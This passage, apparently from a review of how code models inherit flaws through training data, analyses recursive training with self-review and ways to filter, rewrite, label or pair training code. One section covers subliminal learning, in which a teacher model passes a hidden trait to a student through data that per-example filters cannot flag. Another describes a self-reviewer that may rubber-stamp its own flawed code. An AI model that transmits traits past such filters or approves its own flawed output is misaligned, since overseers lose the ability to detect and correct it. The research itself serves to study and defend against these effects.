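Z(x) is the share of programs for the task that the reviewer accepts. Suppose 30 percent of a model's programs are flawed, and a reviewer accepts 90 percent of sound programs and 30 percent of flawed ones. The reviewer then accepts 72 percent of all programs, and 12.5 percent of the accepted programs (9/72) are flawed. If the corpus also had a flaw rate of 30 percent, a in the recurrence would be 0.42.

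If the reviewer instead accepts every program with the same probability, that probability cancels out and q equals p. Song and colleagues prove that training with this kind of self-review is exactly the same as training with no review. Rejecting a random fifth of the programs, for example, does not change the flaw rate.

The researchers present this as a danger of self-review, because a model may come to approve whatever it tends to write. But the calculation does not depend on who the reviewer is, so it applies equally to an external check that cannot detect the flaw.

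Biased review can be worse than none. If a reviewing model accepts 90 percent of flawed programs and 60 percent of sound ones because the flawed ones look more familiar, the share of flawed programs rises from 30 to 39 percent in one round. If each new model trains only on the accepted programs and the bias persists, that share reaches 59 percent after three rounds.

AI review can also work well if the AI closely agrees with a human reviewer. Song and colleagues assume that the two reviewers' probabilities of accepting any given program differ by at most ε, and that the human accepts at least a share z₀ of the output. They show that the absolute differences between each program's probability in the two accepted sets then add up to at most 2ε/z₀. With ε at 0.05 and z₀ at 0.5, the limit is 0.2. If the human accepts only a tenth of the output, the limit rises to 1, so small disagreements can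 matter more when most of the code is bad.

For the experiment, the researchers used four models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a review rule selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selection for 3,000 steps. They compared five rules:

- no review
- accepting programs that Python can compile
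- accepting programs that are at least 50 tokens long and not too repetitive
- keeping the quarter of 20,000 programs with the lowest perplexity according to the model itself
- keeping the quarter of 20,000 programs for which the model most strongly favoured the word "good" over "bad"

The table gives the percentage of short Python tasks solved on two sets of tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, before training and after the fifth round.

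| Model and test | Start | No review | Compiles | Length and repetition | Perplexity | "Good" or "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
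| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2-3B, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B, MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

All 40 final scores are well below the starting scores. The ranking of the rules is much less clear, and it does not favour external checks, although the theory might suggest it would. Self-review with "good" or "bad" had the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. On MBPP+ it was never the best, and for two models skipping review gave a better score than any kind of review. For StarCoder2, skipping review gave better scores than both external checks on both tests.

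Many of these differences are probably due to chance. The paper reports sampling 200 programs per task, but every HumanEval+ score in its detailed tables corresponds to a whole number of solved tasks out of 164. That would be unlikely with 200 attempts per task, so the scores may come from a single attempt per task. SantaCoder's best result would then be 17 solved tasks, compared with 13 for the compile check.

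Another test also suggests that scores vary a lot by chance. With the compile check, Qwen2.5-Coder kept 23 percent of its original score on HumanEval, an easier version of HumanEval+. When the researchers randomly reversed about 5 percent of the check's decisions, the model kept only 4 percent of its score. When they reversed about 20 percent, it kept 26 percent. A noisier check should not help, so single runs are a poor basis for ranking the rules.

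The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the review's source and its selectivity. In the fifth round with Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile check accepted 5,000 of 5,568 candidates, while self-review chose 5,000 of 20,000. Choosing the best quarter could help even if the reviewer's judgement is mediocre.

Compiling is a weak check. Python's compile function mainly finds syntax errors and will accept a program that uses an undefined variable. The researchers ran 500 programs from some of the rounds. Without review, only 4 percent of programs from the fifth round ran without an error. With the compile check, 11.4 percent of programs from the tenth round of a longer run did. The paper emphasises much higher figures, 34.6 and 89.4 percent, which also count programs that stopped because a library was missing. Even a program that runs may give the wrong answer, and none of the five rules used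 unit tests.

Song and colleagues describe the "good" or "bad" reviewer as a rubber stamp whose acceptance scores rose while correctness fell. The evidence for this is thin. The reviewer always kept a quarter of the programs, so its acceptance rate could not rise. The only pass rate that rises in the detailed tables is the perplexity rule's, which went from 17 to 24 percent for SantaCoder but hardly changed for StarCoder2.

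It is also hard to tell how much of the overall decline came from training on generated code. The main runs included no human code, and none of the five rules provided a comparison with the same models fine-tuned on 5,000 human-written programs. Training for 3,000 steps on so few programs might have damaged the models even if people had written the programs. With the compile check, Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval+ score fell from 37.2 to 12.2 percent in the first round. SantaCoder's training loss was around 0.05 in most rounds, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 95 percent. The model had probably memorised much of its training set, or the set was very repetitive.

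In a separate run, the researchers replaced 5 percent of the training set with fresh, verified examples. The model kept 18 percent of its original score, compared with 25 percent when they only filtered the generated code and 36 percent when they did neither. This seems to conflict with Shumailov's result, where keeping 10 percent of the original data almost prevented the decline, but the two experiments used different tasks, models and amounts of data. A single run with 250 verified programs per round is also too little evidence to conclude that human code doesn't help.

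Song and colleagues conclude that stable recursive training needs external verification. Their theory supports a narrower claim, that review must keep distinguishing good code from bad as the model changes. An external test suite is a natural way to do this, but they did not try one in their experiment.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

Review normally covers one program at a time. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which no single example shows it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

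*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers, without telling it that it loves cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

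According to Cloud's team, the effect depends on the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. Training the student to imitate the teacher, even on unrelated data, should then move the student's parameters towards the teacher's, which can also change its behaviour on other subjects.

Later researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues linked it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when this set was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student chose wolves 50 percent of the time when the opening instructions matched those used in training and 13 percent without them, compared with 9 percent for the original model.

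Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when training all the parameters of a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, so LoRA is not necessary. Shared starting parameters are not necessary either, but they matter a great deal. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than every comparison student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting parameters and the order of their training data, only 19 percent did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that the effect is most consistent between models with a common origin, but that it can also pass between models of different origins when the training examples cover a broad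 range of subjects.

Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues created random lists of numbers with the same frequencies as the biased teacher's output. These lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in the larger OLMo models. No single number indicates a preference for cats, so a filter that examines examples separately would not detect the bias.

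Something similar could happen with code. Suppose a developer generates training data with a model that often pastes input into database queries, removes every program that contains a query, and fine-tunes a copy of the same model on the rest. The new model might still pick up the habit. These studies tested preferences such as favourite animals, not coding flaws, so this remains a conjecture.

If the effect does extend to coding flaws, it would matter most for the synthetic data that developers create with their own models. It would also matter for distillation, which Qwen's engineers used to combine several specialist models into one. Tang and colleagues found that preferences transferred more consistently, and with less training, when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. Public code comes from many models and from people, so a hidden trait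 of any one model would probably have much less influence there.

### How closely the experiments match real corpora

The recursive code experiments differ from real training in ways that probably exaggerate the damage. In both experiments, each model trained almost entirely on its predecessor's output, so s was close to 1. Real corpora contain many years of human code, and much of the new code comes from people or from other companies' models. The experiments also used between 5,000 and 50,000 programs per round, while The Stack v2 has hundreds of millions of file versions, so rare patterns are much less likely to disappear from it by chance. In real training, programmers also test and repair some generated code before publishing it, and model developers later train their models with reinforcement learning.

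The reassuring results on accumulation also assume that every round adds the same amount of data, but AI can write code much faster than people did. If each new generation of models doubled the total amount of code, the human share would halve every round. With a at 1.5, the flaw rate would then rise from 10 to about 31 percent in five rounds, compared with about 20 percent when the batches stay the same size. This calculation assumes that developers train on all the code, which they don't.

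A larger gap is that neither code experiment measured the quantities in the recurrence. Perplexity and test scores show whether a model's general performance is declining, but a model can get worse at solving tasks without writing code vulnerable to SQL injection more often, and the reverse is also possible. To estimate *a* for one flaw, researchers would need to train a model on a corpus with a known flaw rate, put its code through realistic review, and count how often the flaw appears in the code that passes. Repeating this with a fixed share of new human code would show whether the rate rises, falls or settles.

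## Changes to training data that reduce inherited errors

Developers can remove flawed code from a training corpus, replace it with a repaired version or label it as flawed. They can also train a model on pairs of flawed and repaired programs, and check AI-written code before adding it to a new corpus. Researchers have tested some of these changes by training models, but others are still proposals.

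### Removing flawed code

The most direct test of filtering is to train two copies of a model, one on a full dataset and one on the same data without the code that a static analysis program flags. Xia and Alalfi (2025) did this in *Taught by the Flawed* with 113,811 Python functions and their descriptions. The program they used, Bandit, flagged 6,965 functions, or about 6 percent. They trained CodeT5, an older code model, on each version of the data and gave both models five prompts that could easily lead to insecure code.

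Each model gave the same answer whenever it received the same prompt, so the comparison consists of five programs from each model, and most of these did not work. One program that should have run a command was mostly the same two lines repeated 54 times. The paper counts another program as correct even though it reads data from a file and then returns a different variable.

The models differed in security on only one prompt, which asked for a function that checks whether a user exists in an SQL database. The model trained on all the data pasted the username into the query, while the other used placeholders, as in a parameterised query. This is the hoped-for difference, but it rests on a single pair of programs, both of which needed corrections before they would run. Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak.

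Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) give firmer evidence in *Quality In, Quality Out*, a much larger experiment and one of the controlled tests in the review by He and colleagues. They started with 4.4 million Python functions and their descriptions from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2, and removed every function that the static analysis program Semgrep flagged or could not parse. They then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model, once on the full set and once on the cleaned set, and had each version write the same 551,641 functions.

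| | In the full training set | Output after full training set | Output after cleaned training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a quality issue | 4.98% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Invalid syntax | 0.84% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval tasks solved | – | 51% | 50% |

The model trained on the full set wrote flagged code about as often as the set contained it, and cleaning the set reduced that rate by nearly two thirds. Invalid syntax, however, was more than eight times as common in the output as in the training set, and removing all the invalid examples made little difference. Most of the syntax errors therefore seem to come from the model rather than the data, and cleaning the data can do little about those. The small difference on HumanEval could easily be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 164 tasks.

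Most of the flagged issues were unrelated to security. The next table gives approximate issue counts for the output, calculated from the totals and percentages that Improta and colleagues report.

| Type of issue | After full training set | After cleaned training set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Good practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | −45% |
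| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | −32% |

The headline result therefore overstates the security benefit. Cleaning still removed almost half of the security issues, a substantial gain for a step that discarded only 6 percent of the data. In one example, the first model protected an identifier with MD5, a hash function that is no longer secure, while the second used the stronger SHA-256.

The remaining issues may come partly from pretraining. DeepSeek-Coder had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens that Improta and colleagues could not clean, and without fine-tuning it wrote flagged code 7.09 percent of the time. The experiment therefore shows that clean fine-tuning data can reduce flaws in an existing model, but it did not test the effect of cleaning the whole pretraining corpus.

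The amount of flawed code in the training data also seems to matter. Improta and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Cotroneo and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets with different shares of vulnerable functions. Models trained on a larger share produced vulnerable code more often. The sets were artificial and had fewer than 700 functions each, so the results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real corpus.

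### Filtering by compilation or quality

Some filters detect signs of low quality instead of specific flaws. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) tested several by continuing the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model from Meta, on about 50 billion tokens, 16 percent of which were code. The runs differed only in their code, which came from the Python part of The Stack v2.

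The first filter removed every sample that Python could not compile, 9.7 percent of the total. The second removed about a third of the rest for low scores from Pylint, a program that checks for style problems and common mistakes. Together the filters raised the model's HumanEval score by 1 to 2 points, or two or three tasks. Also removing samples that a larger model graded low raised the score by less than another point.

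Discarding about 40 percent of the code did no visible harm to correctness but brought little benefit. The team did not measure security. A program that unsafely pastes input into a query can still compile and get a good style score.

Developers have reported much better results from quality filters combined with other changes. Kadam reports that the developers of phi-1, a small 2023 model, had GPT-4 rate the educational value of about 100,000 files, then trained a classifier on the ratings to filter the rest of the web code. The model solved 50.6 percent of HumanEval tasks, but its training data also included textbooks that GPT-3.5 had written, so this score does not show how much the filter contributed.

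Filtering training data can save computation, but it can also remove something useful that the main benchmark does not measure. CleanTest, a filter by He et al. for training examples of Java unit tests, shortened fine-tuning by 25 percent on one dataset and 10 percent on another. Most results improved, but in one setting the tests written by one model, StarCoder, compiled 10.61 percent less often. The review also cites an experiment in which removing long files made models better at short tasks but worse at handling long files.

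### What scanners miss

In the experiment by Improta and colleagues, the same scanner cleaned the training data and scored the model's output. This can make a filter look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 functions have a flaw and the scanner detects it in 40 of them. Removing those 40 leaves 60 flawed functions among 960, or 6.3 percent. A model that reproduces the flaw at the same rate as its training data will then write it 6.3 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. But the rate measured by the scanner will fall from 4 percent to zero, because it misses all the remaining flaws.

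The team checked 400 of Semgrep's warnings by hand and found that 97.75 percent were correct. This shows that false alarms were rare, but not how many flaws Semgrep missed. He and colleagues cite a check of another scanner that measured both error rates. Its warnings were correct 96 percent of the time, and it found 79 percent of the insecure patterns that its 189 rules were supposed to cover. The 79 percent excludes flaws outside those rules, so the scanner must find a smaller share of all flaws.

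A scanner can easily recognise a call to MD5 because the name appears in the code, but a missing permission check is harder to find because it may leave no suspicious text. Kadam cites an experiment in which AI repeatedly revised code, and a static analysis check raised the rate of hidden deterioration from 12.5 to 20.8 percent. The scanner's rules did not detect when a revision removed defensive code.

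Whether a function is safe can depend on code outside it. A function that pastes a table name into a query is dangerous if a visitor supplies the name, but harmless if the name comes from a fixed list elsewhere in the program. A scanner that reads one function at a time cannot distinguish these cases, so it must either miss some vulnerable functions or remove some safe ones.

Human reviewers can take more of this into account, but they are far too slow to check a whole corpus. One audit in the review by He and colleagues took about 108 hours of work for 333 samples, roughly 20 minutes each. At that rate, reading the 87.2 million file versions in the smaller edition of The Stack v2 would take about 28 million hours.

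### Replacing, rewriting and deduplicating

When someone has already fixed a file, a developer can replace the old version with the fixed one. The audit of The Stack v2 showed that version histories can be used to find such fixes. Unlike removal, replacement keeps the rest of the file and adds a sound example. If 300 of 1,000 programs are flawed and fixes exist for 100 of them, removing those 100 lowers the flaw rate from 30 percent to 22.2 percent, while replacing them lowers it to 20 percent.

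Like the audit, this method works only on flaws that someone has already fixed. By the rough estimate given earlier, only about 1.5 percent of file versions in the smaller edition have a known later fix. The newest version of a file may also contain new bugs. He and colleagues recommend using version histories to flag files that may be outdated, buggy or vulnerable, but they do not report training a model to test the idea.

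The earlier comparison of old Java bugs and their fixes suggests that replacement would help somewhat, but an experiment in which researchers choose the training data could show a smaller effect.

Rewriting can improve code that no one has fixed. After filtering their Python code, Fujii and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite it in two steps. The first step improved names, structure, error handling and documentation. Models trained on this code still called functions that did not exist and used slow algorithms, so the second step made each program self-contained and more efficient. The first step raised the HumanEval score by 7 to 9 points and the second by another 5 to 6, far more than any of the filters did.

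Rewriting took 22 percent more computation than having the same model grade the code. It also lowered scores by about 10 points on the short tasks in MBPP. The team traced the drop to function names: MBPP's tests require particular and often unconventional names, and models trained on the rewritten code tended to write conventional ones. The team therefore left MBPP out of its evaluation. Leaving it out is reasonable for measuring programming ability, but real programs also depend on exact names, so the problem extends beyond the benchmark.

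Part of the gain probably came from the larger model's own knowledge. A rewritten program is partly generated code, and Fujii and colleagues note that it may reflect the preferences of the model that rewrote it. They also warn that insecure patterns from public code may remain, which they did not test for.

Whether rewriting reduces a flaw depends on how common the flaw is. Suppose the rewriting model repairs 60 percent of flawed programs but introduces the same flaw into 5 percent of sound ones. If 30 percent of programs have the flaw, rewriting lowers the rate to 15.5 percent. If only 2 percent have it, the rate rises to 5.7 percent. A developer could avoid some of this damage by rewriting only the programs that a scanner flags.

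Other attempts at rewriting have had mixed results. In He and colleagues' DataRecipe project, completely redesigning the training data improved every model tested, but restructuring the code alone or correcting mismatched instructions alone had no clear overall effect.

Deduplication is standard practice, but its effect on inherited flaws is poorly understood. He and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on 30 to 40 percent of a dataset gave slightly better results than fine-tuning on all of it. The selection removed repetition, noise and weak examples together, so the gain could have come from removing any of them. They also point out that the published work on The Stack v2 does not measure how each of its filters affected the finished model.

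Removing copies can raise or lower the flaw rate, depending on which version people copied more. To help lower it, a developer could check the version history before discarding near-duplicates and, if one copy is a repaired version of the others, keep that one. This would take little more effort than ordinary deduplication, at least for files whose history is available.

### Labelling flawed code instead of removing it

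Removing every example of a flaw from the training data also removes the examples a model could use to learn to recognise it. This could be a serious loss for a coding assistant that has to review old projects or repair vulnerabilities. Labelling the flawed examples is a way to keep them without teaching the model to write such code by default.

Korbak and colleagues tested this approach in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored text automatically during pretraining and put one marker before good passages and another before bad ones. The model learned to predict both kinds, and when they later used it, they supplied the good marker so that it would write text like the good passages. This method gave the best balance between avoiding unwanted output and keeping general abilities among the five they compared. It reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of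 ten. One of their three tasks was to make Python code follow the official style guide, but none concerned security flaws.

The earlier 30 percent example shows why labels can work. In a corpus with 300 flawed continuations and 700 sound ones, a scanner that finds 79 percent of the flawed ones and raises no false alarms would mislabel the other 63 as good. A model that matches the corpus will produce flawed code 8.3 percent of the time (63 out of 763) when given the good label. Removing the continuations the scanner finds would give the same rate.

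In this simple model, therefore, labelling does not make code any safer than removal does. It does also teach the code model what flawed code looks like, which is an advantage. But the code model can still write such code if somebody supplies the bad label, or perhaps if the surrounding project is full of similar flaws. Labelling also relies on the same scanners as removal, so it misses the same flaws.

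SVEN, a method from 2023, applies a similar idea to security. It trains two prefixes, short sequences of numbers that steer the model towards secure or vulnerable code, instead of putting a written label in the text. The model's own parameters stay fixed. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) also trains on matching secure and vulnerable code to steer the model, but its method lets a developer adjust the strength of the effect afterwards without further training.

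### Training on pairs of flawed and repaired code

SVEN needs little data because its examples come in pairs, with a function before and after a security fix. The two versions differ mainly in the flaw, so the model can learn the difference directly. According to He and colleagues, SVEN's roughly 1,600 hand-selected examples worked better for both security and correctness than an unchecked set about 19 times as large. One reason is that security commits often contain unrelated changes, which teach the model nothing about the flaw.

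Ordinary imitation makes poor use of pairs of flawed and fixed code. If a fix changes 4 of a function's 200 tokens, the 196 unchanged tokens still supply 98 percent of the terms in the training loss. Kadam explains that SVEN and a later method, SafeCoder, therefore calculate the loss only on the parts that changed.

SafeCoder also penalises the vulnerable version. For a place where the two versions differ, its loss has roughly this form:

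L = −log q(secure) − log(1 − q(vulnerable))

Here q is the probability that the model assigns to each version. The first term rewards imitation of the secure code. The second, the unlikelihood term, is smallest when the probability of the vulnerable code is zero. The ordinary training loss is lowest when the model gives a flaw that appears in 30 percent of examples a probability of 30 percent, whereas this loss is lowest when that probability is zero, however common the flaw was in the corpus. However, the developer has to know which version is vulnerable, and the training covers only the kinds of flaw that appear in the pairs.

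Preference training uses the same pairs to raise the probability of the secure version relative to the vulnerable one. Here too, it helps to focus on security-related tokens. Localized Preference Optimization, one such method, limits the comparison to these tokens because a method that compared whole programs had proved ineffective.

Suitable pairs are scarce, so some researchers generate them. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues describe ProSec, which uses synthetic code built around common types of weakness. They report that SafeCoder improved the security of generated code by about 30 percent, and that models trained on ProSec's data did up to 25.2 percent better than models trained on other datasets, such as SafeCoder's. Each project used its own tests, and neither figure measures whether the safer code still worked.

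That omission matters because a program can avoid a vulnerability simply by not working. Kadam cites an evaluation in which static analysis overestimated security by a factor of 7 to 21. Between 37 and 60 percent of the programs it counted as secure did not work. In another evaluation, earlier methods of security training often reduced the share of code that was both safe and correct by 14 to 54 percent.

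Security training looks less effective on tests that require code to be both working and secure. *SoK* found that SafeCoder helped most on BaxBench's web applications but did not clearly help on CWEval, a set of shorter tasks. On both benchmarks, PurpCode, a model trained with reinforcement learning on security tasks, wrote less code that met both requirements than the model it started from.

However, good results may not require much data. *SecPI* (2026) fine-tuned reasoning models on about 1,300 records of a model thinking through security risks before writing code. The resulting models wrote secure code more reliably than PurpCode, which was trained on 78,000 samples, and did not need a security reminder in the prompt. Their results on unrelated programming tasks stayed fairly stable. So few records may be enough because they teach a way of checking code instead of individual fixes.

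In October 2026, Kadam published a controlled comparison that included two versions of Google's Gemma 4 model, one with 31 billion parameters and one with 26 billion. Kadam fine-tuned each model either on examples or on preference pairs. The fine-tuned and original models all wrote four programs per task, and an automatic ranking chose the best of the four, so that extra attempts could not account for any difference between the fine-tuned models and the originals.

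| Model and training | Programs flagged for security issues | Working and secure, CWEval | Working and secure, BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B, original | 35.6% | 55.4% | 40.1% |
| Gemma 31B, examples | 32.1% | 53.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 31B, preference pairs | 28.5% | 54.8% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 26B, original | 38.3% | 50.4% | 37.1% |
| Gemma 26B, examples | 30.8% | 55.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemma 26B, preference pairs | 29.9% | 56.4% | 35.9% |

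Both kinds of fine-tuning clearly reduced the share of programs that static analysis flagged. None of the changes in the last two columns was large enough to rule out chance. The smaller model's CWEval scores rose by 5 to 6 points, which might be a real improvement, but the margin of error was more than 8 points.

The effect on correctness also depended on the test. All the fine-tuned versions of the 31-billion-parameter model, including one trained with reinforcement learning, scored 7.7 to 10.6 points lower on HumanEval+ than a single attempt by the original. Fine-tuning, like Kadam's other methods, made no clear difference on newer programming contests, so the losses may not reflect a general decline in the model's ability to write working code.

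In a wider comparison, Kadam tested 29 methods for improving security, including prompts, automatic repair and training. Compared with choosing the best of several ordinary attempts, 23 of them reduced the number of warnings from a rule-based scanner, but only 6 produced more code that both worked and was secure. Both counts include differences that could be due to chance.

Fine-tuning has a practical advantage over repeated attempts. It took several hours to a few days in these experiments, but afterwards the model needs only one attempt per task. If that attempt were as secure as the result of repeated attempts, a service that answers millions of requests would save considerable computation. Kadam found that 3 of 10 training methods, including some for speed and readability, beat the better of two ordinary attempts on all their target measures, but none beat the best of about four.

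### Checking AI-written code before it enters a corpus

The methods described so far work on code from any source. If developers can identify AI-written code, they can also treat it separately to reduce the errors that one model passes to the next.

Provenance labels would make this easier. A coding tool could record its name and version with every commit, and a company collecting the code could store that record with each file. He et al. suggest that developers record the source and version of everything they collect and the version of every filter they apply.

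A tool could also hide a signal, called a watermark, in the code itself by slightly favouring certain word choices. The review includes one example. A watermark works only if the company running the model adds it, so it would not identify code from models without one.

A label that records who or what wrote a piece of code does not show whether the code is sound, so excluding code labeled as AI-written can lower or raise a corpus's flaw rate. Suppose AI wrote 30 percent of a new corpus and the human code has a flaw rate of 20 percent. If the AI-written code has a flaw rate of 30 percent, excluding all of it lowers the overall rate from 23 to 20 percent. If labels identify only half of it, excluding that half lowers the overall rate to 21.8 percent. But if the AI-written code has a flaw rate of 10 percent, excluding all of it raises the overall rate from 17 to 20 percent. Labels are therefore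 most useful for measuring the flaw rates of human and AI-written code separately and deciding which code needs closer checks.

A simpler method is a date cut-off. A developer who uses only code from before capable code models existed can avoid nearly all AI-written code without any labels, but the corpus becomes outdated. A paper by He and colleagues cites a test on the programming language Rust in which models solved 56.1 percent of tasks that used features from within their training period but only 32.5 percent of those that used newer ones. Models also referred to non-existent software packages more often when the topic was recent.

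An early cut-off would also exclude many security fixes. In the audit of The Stack v2, half of the commits that fixed publicly recorded vulnerabilities were made after June 2020. A corpus that ended then would have contained the flawed files without those fixes. Developers could reduce this problem by including newer commits that repair known flaws, even if an AI tool helped write them.

Testing code before adding it to a corpus addresses the flaws directly, whoever wrote the code. For the pasted-in query, the test should include a name with an apostrophe, such as O'Reilly, and an input that tries to retrieve other people's records. For a file server, the test should request a file outside the public folder, using software that sends the address unchanged. The choice of test matters. In the experiments with repeated training, checking only that code compiled did not prevent a steep decline.

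Testing code by running it is practical for synthetic examples, because a developer can generate each task with the tests and software it needs. It is much harder for files from public projects. Almost half of the suspect Node.js file servers, for example, would not start automatically. A developer who rejected every such file would lose a lot of sound code, especially code that needs a database, special hardware or another company's service.

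He and colleagues suggest using inexpensive automatic checks first, then running code where suitable tests exist, and saving human review for doubtful or high-risk cases. They drew these steps from separate studies, none of which tested the whole sequence.
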